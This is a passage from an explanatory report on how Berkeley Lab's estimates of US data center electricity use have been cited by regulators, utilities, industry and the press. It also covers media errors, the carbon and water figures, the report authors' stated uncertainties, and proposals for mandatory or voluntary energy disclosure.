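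Even a complete survey would not directly check the 4.4% figure. *Information is Power* (2026), a paper by Americans for Responsible Innovation in favor of federal transparency, points out in a note that Berkeley Lab also counts servers in small businesses, branch offices and telecom sites. Large cloud facilities and rented data centers held 74% of servers in 2023, and some of the rest are in rooms well below 1 MW. EIA's total could therefore be lower than Berkeley Lab's even if both were correct. The survey would also only partly address Masanet's complaint about delay, since the 2027 round would collect data for 2026.

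Congress has since added a second way to collect data, through the utilities. On December 3, 2026, President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. According to *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), in the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, the law requires EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, on which utilities report their electricity sales each year. Utilities have the meter readings, but their sales figures exclude power that a data center generates for itself.

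### State commissions

Utility regulators have encountered the 2024 report in reading lists and briefings as well as in formal filings. NARUC, their national association, included it among more than 40 publications in its *Large Load Literature Review* (2025). In June 2025, Natalie Mims Frick of Berkeley Lab presented the report's growth estimate to state advocates for utility customers, then discussed forecasting, grid connections and the rates that large customers should pay (Frick 2025). In slides prepared for a Montana legislative committee in May 2026, Berkeley Lab (2026) gave the report's full range for 2028 and the annual growth it implies, 13% to 27%.

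At the Energy Bar Association's *FELJ Symposium on Data Center Issues* (2025), a speaker said data centers might double their 4.4% share, "or as much as quadruple that", and reach 12%. But 12% is about 2.7 times 4.4%, not four times.

The industry has cited the report in formal proceedings on large-load tariffs, which are special rates and contract terms for very big customers. The Data Center Coalition, the operators' trade association, cited it in testimony to a state commission, apparently at the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission's *En Banc Hearing Concerning Interconnection and Tariffs for Large Load Customers* in April 2025. At that hearing, the coalition argued over practical terms, beginning with the minimum length of contracts. Amazon and the state's consumer advocates also testified. In such cases, operators can cite a high national forecast to show that demand is coming, and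 consumer advocates can cite it to show how much other customers stand to lose.

Microsoft had already disputed the local forecast in Georgia, telling the state's commission that Georgia Power was probably overestimating data center load in its updated long-term plan, Latitude Media reported. Microsoft buys power from Georgia Power, so each company knew things the other did not. Berkeley Lab's report could not have shown which company was right, even if it had existed then.

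### Equipment counts and utility forecasts

Utilities need to know where data centers will be built, which national totals do not show. A single campus can use a gigawatt, as Frost told the April 2025 hearing. Running at that level all year, it would consume 8.8 TWh, between 1.5% and 2.7% of Berkeley Lab's national totals for 2028. If the developer chooses Ohio over Georgia, the national figure stays the same, but a utility in Ohio gains a very large customer and one in Georgia may have planned a power plant it does not need. Utilities also have to plan for the hour of highest demand, which an annual total does not give.

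The two kinds of forecast also use different evidence. Berkeley Lab counts the equipment that manufacturers have shipped or expect to ship. Utilities rely heavily on requests from customers, which don't commit the customers to build. If a developer asks four utilities for 500 MW each but intends to use only one site, the four forecasts together overstate the developer's demand by 1,500 MW. Brattle's *Large Loads Interconnection Tariff Designs and State Actions* (2025) lists speculative requests among the reasons that utilities have trouble forecasting load.

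Turk cited both kinds of number in his testimony. Just after Berkeley Lab's range, he quoted a finding by the consultancy Grid Strategies that planners' five-year forecasts of load growth had risen from 23 GW to 128 GW in two years. Berkeley Lab's projected growth for data centers is 17 to 46 GW of average load. The 128 GW also includes factories, vehicles and all other load growth, so the gap between the figures does not measure speculation. But a national equipment count can show when utilities' data center forecasts add up to more servers than anyone expects to buy, though not which utility's forecast is too high.

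The count by Smith and colleagues is also an imperfect check because it relies on planned shipments, and those plans can change as sharply as the chip forecasts did between the two Berkeley Lab reports.

Shehabi and colleagues warned in the 2024 report that ratepayers could bear the cost of grid investment that goes unused. A utility that builds a line or a power plant for a data center normally recovers the money over decades through its rates. If the data center never opens, or closes early, the remaining customers may have to pay.

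Commissions can limit that risk without knowing which forecast is right. The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy Technical Analysis Survey* (2026) describes options including large-load tariffs, customer contributions to construction costs, and exit fees. Such terms also discourage developers who are not serious. In *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US*, Martucci (2026) reported that these measures were spreading, but were complicated by public opposition to data centers, changing state policies, and the way utilities make their profits. Regulated utilities generally earn a return on what they build, so they have little reason to doubt a high forecast.

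The Department of Energy treated 50 GW of new data center load as fixed in its 2025 blackout study. In an October 2026 filing about the grid operator PJM, it argued for continuously tracking whether each project enters service or "is delayed, reduced, or cancelled", according to Howland (2026), in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*. The Department wanted this information so that the customers responsible for new power plants would pay for them.

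The law Trump signed in December applies a similar principle to transmission. Large computing customers must pay all the transmission costs assigned to them, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026), and federal regulators have 90 days to propose the rules. Those rules will have to address developers who cancel their projects, because the utility may then have no customer to bill unless it has already taken a deposit or signed a contract with an exit fee.

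## Press coverage and Shehabi's own account of the limits

Berkeley Lab gave a range for data center energy use in 2028. Reuters and E&E News, which covers energy policy, used only the high end of that range in their December 2024 headlines.

### Headlines on the two reports

The first story was Reuters' *US data-center power use could nearly triple by 2028, DOE-backed report says*, published the day the Department of Energy announced the 2024 report. Reuters opened with data centers using "as much as 12%" of the country's electricity and gave the full range two paragraphs later. "Nearly triple" fits the high case for data centers' share of electricity, which would rise 2.7-fold. Their consumption would rise 3.3-fold in that case and 1.8-fold in the low one. Reuters also said the growth would happen in "the next three years", but Berkeley Lab projected it over five, from 2023 to 2028.

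The units were a bigger problem, because Reuters wrote that data centers' "annual energy use" could reach 74 to 132 gigawatts, a unit of power rather than energy. Those are Berkeley Lab's capacity figures, which assume that facilities on average use half the power they could draw. A reader who took 132 GW as a constant load would calculate 1,156 TWh a year, or about 24% of national electricity instead of 12%.

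Plautz's (2024) E&E News article, *Data center energy demand could triple by 2028*, likewise opened with a possible tripling and "as much as 12 percent". Plautz also quoted Avi Shultz, who ran the Department office that funded the report, as calling the growth "a success story in American innovation and investment". Seven months later, the Department cited the same report in its study, where it warned of a hundredfold rise in outages.

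Coverage of the 2025 Update was more restrained, perhaps because Berkeley Lab had by then published a central estimate. Marshall (2026), in *US data centers' electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*, gave that estimate, 11.8% of US electricity, directly under the headline, followed by a range of 9.5% to 15%. This time the headline understated the growth. In the Reference Case, consumption rises from 192 TWh in 2024 to 649 TWh in 2030, 3.4 times as much, and even the lowest estimate is 2.7 times the 2024 figure. Marshall's story correctly said that data centers' share of US electricity would somewhat more than double.

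A photo caption with the story said, citing unnamed researchers, that data centers then used 4.5% of US electricity and would account for more than 40% of demand growth over five years. Smith and colleagues give 4.7% for 2024 and 33% of growth through 2030, so the caption probably drew on another source.

### How much of the electricity goes to AI

Reuters accurately described AI as the main cause of the projected growth. Attributing all data center electricity use to AI is a different claim, and it is more common in articles about AI than in news stories about Berkeley Lab's reports.

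In May 2025 James O'Donnell and Casey Crownhart published an investigation in MIT Technology Review, *We did the math on AI's energy footprint*. They wrote that 4.4% of "all the energy in the US" went to data centers, but that figure is a share of electricity, a mistake the Biden White House also made. They also used Berkeley Lab's projections to estimate that by 2028 AI alone could consume as much electricity as 22% of US households. In a summary, Energy Central, a site for the power industry, put the amount behind that comparison at "up to 326 TWh" a year. This must be near the top of the range, because in Berkeley Lab's low case all US data centers would use only 325 TWh.

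The technology forum Slashdot soon published a summary of the investigation, *AI Set To Consume Electricity Equivalent To 22% of US Homes*, without the qualifications. It wrote that data centers were "expected to triple their share" to 12%.

According to Shehabi and colleagues, AI servers used a little over 40 of the 176 TWh in 2023, or about 23% of data center electricity and 1% of all US electricity, not counting their cooling. For 2030, Smith and colleagues put AI servers at 55% of the total in the Reference Case, 53% if fewer chips are installed, and 59% if inference servers draw more power. Adding overhead at the PUE that the update gives for AI facilities would raise the 55% to about 62%. AI accounted for a minority of the data center use behind the 4.4% figure, but it will probably account for a majority by the end of the decade.

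The software developer Simon Willison (2025) criticized the investigation, complaining that writers group together anything that could loosely count as AI. He cited a passage near the start in which O'Donnell and Crownhart say AI hardware doubled data centers' energy consumption between 2017 and 2023.

The complaint is fair, but the passage follows Berkeley Lab closely. Shehabi and colleagues wrote in their summary that the growth of AI servers "has caused" total demand to more than double over those years. But by their figures, AI servers accounted for only roughly 40 TWh of the 100 TWh increase in total use from 2018 to 2023, or perhaps half the increase once cooling and other overhead are included. Much of the rest came from conventional servers, whose consumption doubled between 2014 and 2023.

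Other writers have also used data center figures to represent AI, with varying care. Zewe (2026), in the MIT news article *A faster way to estimate AI power consumption*, attributed the projected "up to 12 percent" to the explosive growth of AI and left out the low estimate. Scientific American's *AI Needs to Be More Energy-Efficient* openly calls data centers a "convenient proxy" for AI and gives the full range of 325 to 580 TWh. However, data centers were a poor proxy for AI in 2023 because most of their computing was for other purposes.

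### The carbon and water figures

Shehabi and colleagues also estimated that generating electricity for data centers in 2023 released greenhouse gases equivalent to 61 million metric tons of carbon dioxide. They estimated that the data centers consumed 66 billion liters of water on site that year, up from 21 billion in 2014, and that power plants consumed nearly 800 billion liters more to supply them. Consumption here means water lost to the local supply, mainly through evaporation.

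The figures for carbon emissions and power plant water use depend on where data centers are. The team assigned each county to a balancing authority, the organization that matches supply and demand on its part of the grid. It calculated the average emissions and water consumption per kilowatt-hour that each authority supplied, including imports from its neighbors, and applied those averages to the data centers in the area. Nationally, each kilowatt-hour used by data centers accounted for an average of 0.34 kg of emissions and 4.52 liters of water, close to the 0.35 kg and 4.35 liters for all US electricity. The water evaporates from power plant cooling systems and hydroelectric reservoirs, which may be far from any data center.

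This method treats every data center in an area as if it used the same mix of electricity sources. It leaves out power plants that data centers run on site and power purchase agreements, under which a company buys the output of a particular plant, such as a wind or solar farm. Shehabi and colleagues warned that these could change the results significantly. Counting solar contracts would lower the emissions attributed to a company, while counting an on-site gas plant would raise them where the grid is clean and might lower them where it depends on coal.

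In *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers*, Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026) estimated the electricity sources of 403 individual very large data centers from May 2024 to April 2025. They found that this electricity produced about 560 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, 52% more than the US average of 369 grams. At that rate, Berkeley Lab's 176 TWh would have produced about 99 million metric tons instead of 61 million. But the two estimates cover different facilities and years and use different methods, so the gap does not show that Berkeley Lab's figure is too low.

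The Slashdot summary follows Berkeley Lab's projections with a statement, credited only to "researchers", that data centers' electricity is 48% more carbon-intensive than average. Readers could easily misattribute that finding to Berkeley Lab, which estimated a carbon intensity slightly below average.

Time's headline *Over 400 American AI Data Centers Use As Much Electricity As Wisconsin* (Shah, 2026) also called Guidi and colleagues' sites "AI data centers", although Guidi and colleagues describe them as serving cloud computing as well. LAist's *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution* (2026) more accurately described them as the country's 400 largest data centers, with annual emissions greater than Denmark's.

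The figure for water used at power plants to supply data centers, 800 billion liters, is 12 times the figure for water used on-site, 66 billion liters, so confusing the two is a serious error. Agarwal and Beharry (2025), in *A Transparency-Based Approach to Regulating the Resource Footprint of U.S. Data Centers*, an article in a Stanford student journal, wrote that data centers consumed "800 billion liters of water in operation and maintenance". The sentence begins with the cooling of servers, so a reader would conclude that the cooling systems used all of it. A town worried about its water supply would greatly overestimate how much water a data center takes locally. Legislators might also expect too much from rules on cooling, which can reduce on-site water use but affect water use at power plants only by changing how much electricity data centers use.

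Smith and colleagues did not publish new carbon or water totals in the 2025 Update, so the 2023 estimates remain the latest in the series.

### What Shehabi says is unknown

Shehabi has been more cautious about such numbers than many of the people who quote them. At a 2019 conference organized by the trade publication DCD (Data Center Dynamics), he said that Berkeley Lab forecasts the energy use of refrigerators 30 years ahead but "can't do that for the IT sector", where even a couple of years is hard. He criticized "sensational numbers", such as projections that IT would rise to 20% of the world's energy use. He said these were extrapolated from static figures, and that if the numbers keep changing every year, no one will take the subject seriously.

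He was just as tentative about his own team's findings. In *The evolution of data center energy use*, a month before the 2024 report came out, Shehabi (2024) wrote "Continuation?" after the trend found in each of the three reports. The first two trends had not continued, and for the new report he asked whether demand would triple again by 2030. He also put a question mark after a tripling between 2017 and 2023, which was changed to "more than double" in the published report.

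Shehabi presented those slides at a National Academies workshop. According to the proceedings, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence–Related Data Center Electricity Use and Emissions* (2025), he said growth could flatten again or could continue as AI improved and shortages of chips and power eased. In his view, another plateau would require an innovation as fundamental as the shift to cloud computing. He did not expect more efficient chips to be enough, because demand for computing seemed almost unlimited and efficiency "just allows us to compute more".

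At the same workshop, Shehabi asked Thomas Wilson of EPRI whether data centers were using the new capacity that utilities were supplying or buying it for later. Wilson said this was unclear, but that long waiting lists for GPU time suggested data centers were using the capacity as soon as they could. The answer matters for Berkeley Lab's assumption that average load is half of capacity.

His most specific list of unknowns comes from a webinar that the Environmental Law Institute held in February 2025. In his slides, Shehabi (2025), in *2024 U.S. Data Center Energy Use Report*, named three gaps in the data:

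- how many GPUs manufacturers will ship
- how operators run their GPU servers
- where data centers are, how large they are, and who supplies their electricity

The first two limits affect the national total. The third makes it hard to say anything about a particular region, and utilities need regional figures.

Shehabi wrote that forecasts of three to four years can draw on chip orders and buildings under construction, but that longer timelines are "anyone's guess, especially when considering local demands". The 2024 report's projection to 2028 just fits within that limit. The 2025 Update, which he co-wrote, uses data from late 2025 and projects to 2030, so its last year is outside the limit. Smith and colleagues consider the chip forecasts especially uncertain beyond the six months to two years that orders cover.

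Power planning requires forecasts that extend beyond the period Shehabi considers reliable. The Department of Energy estimates that adding new generation takes more than four and a half years, so a plant started today would open after that period ends.

Shehabi believes the figures can explain the causes of growth. He said in 2019 that Berkeley Lab wanted to give industry, consumers and policymakers information for their decisions. When the 2024 report came out, he told Berkeley Lab's news office that knowing what drives energy use "helps us think about what opportunities there are for efficiencies". DCD later introduced a podcast interview with him by saying his work aimed to give regulators and companies accurate figures on "a secretive sector".

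On energy supply, Shehabi told the National Academies workshop that growth should be clean and avoid a return to fossil fuels. He said data centers could lead the way because they are flexible and their owners want to cut emissions. The Department later cited his report while pursuing a different policy.

### Openness or compulsory reporting

In his own remarks, Shehabi has called for companies to be more open about their energy use. At the 2019 conference, he said it was ironic that an industry that relies on data to improve its operations released so little about its energy use. He said companies withheld the data "for proprietary reasons" and suggested that they give anonymized data to an unbiased third party, such as a national laboratory. In 2024 he told the National Academies workshop that the lack of transparency was one of the biggest obstacles to accurate models, and that securely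 shared data would improve them. He neither called for nor opposed a law requiring companies to report in these remarks.

Some companies at the 2019 conference shared their total electricity use. Adam Kramer of the data center company Switch said there should be no "secret sauce" about the megawatt-hours a company uses, and that Switch used about 600,000 a year. Google's representative gave its latest published figure, about 10 TWh. Such totals are useful for checking a national estimate, but they do not show what equipment used the electricity or how heavily that equipment was used.

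Shehabi and his co-authors made more detailed proposals in the 2024 report. They recommended publishing the report every year or "biannual[ly]", since there had been only three in nearly 20 years. The 2025 Update followed 18 months later. They also proposed a repository to which companies would send energy data. Organizations that already anonymize and combine data for other industries would help do the same with this data before publication. The proposal was meant to answer the objection that details such as server configurations and workloads are trade secrets. They did not say whether companies would have to take part.

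Anonymizing data works best for national totals. Cloud companies' largest sites and rented data centers accounted for almost 80% of server electricity in 2023, and a few companies dominate some local markets. Publishing the total for a county with two large data centers would let each owner work out the other's use. The repository could therefore improve the assumptions about how servers run, but it would do less to fill the third gap on Shehabi's list, which is where data centers are and who supplies their electricity.

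O'Donnell and Crownhart made the report's criticism of the industry sound stronger than it was. In a passage reprinted by the blog FlowingData, they wrote that the Berkeley researchers found companies' disclosures "simply not enough to make reasonable projections" about future demand or to estimate its emissions. Shehabi and colleagues wrote that missing data "significantly limits" their analysis, but they published projections and estimated emissions for 2023. O'Donnell and Crownhart also quoted the researchers' remark that data centers are growing with "little consideration" for how to fit them into the grid. In the report, that remark follows a narrower complaint that companies do not disclose the details of their on-site generation, power contracts and carbon credits.

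Outsiders can also learn something without disclosure. In *Reactions to MIT Technology Review's report on AI and the environment*, Masley objected to the report's claim that without disclosure "we have little to go on at all". He took a high estimate of the number of chips that Microsoft and OpenAI own, 800,000, and assumed that all of them ran at 700 watts around the clock to answer a billion ChatGPT prompts a day. That gives at most 13.4 watt-hours per prompt, not counting cooling, but does not show how far below that figure actual use is.

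The 2024 team wrote that "much greater transparency is needed", but the 2025 Update is milder on disclosure. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that significant data gaps remain, but in their conclusion they recommend collecting data "in partnership with the data center industry" and measuring equipment directly, and do not repeat the proposal for a repository. They had already held a workshop at an industry meeting in October 2025, where participants gave detailed information about servers' power use. Masanet, who did not co-write the update, had by then asked Congress for federal data collection.

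Agarwal and Beharry went well beyond Berkeley Lab's proposals. They would require annual reports from every data center with a capacity of at least 500 kilowatts. They cite the European Union's rules for that threshold, which is half the one in EIA's proposed survey. Companies would report to the Department of Energy and, if publicly listed, to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The largest sites would need outside audits, and companies that failed to comply could face fines. The government would publish each site's figures under its owner's name instead of anonymizing them.

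They argue that this would not expose trade secrets, because companies would report only their electricity use by source, their water use, their share of renewable energy, and any reuse of heat, energy or water. Shehabi's team therefore could not learn from the reports which servers a site contains or how busy they are. The repository was meant to collect that equipment data, but a voluntary one could get as few responses as EIA's early pilot survey.
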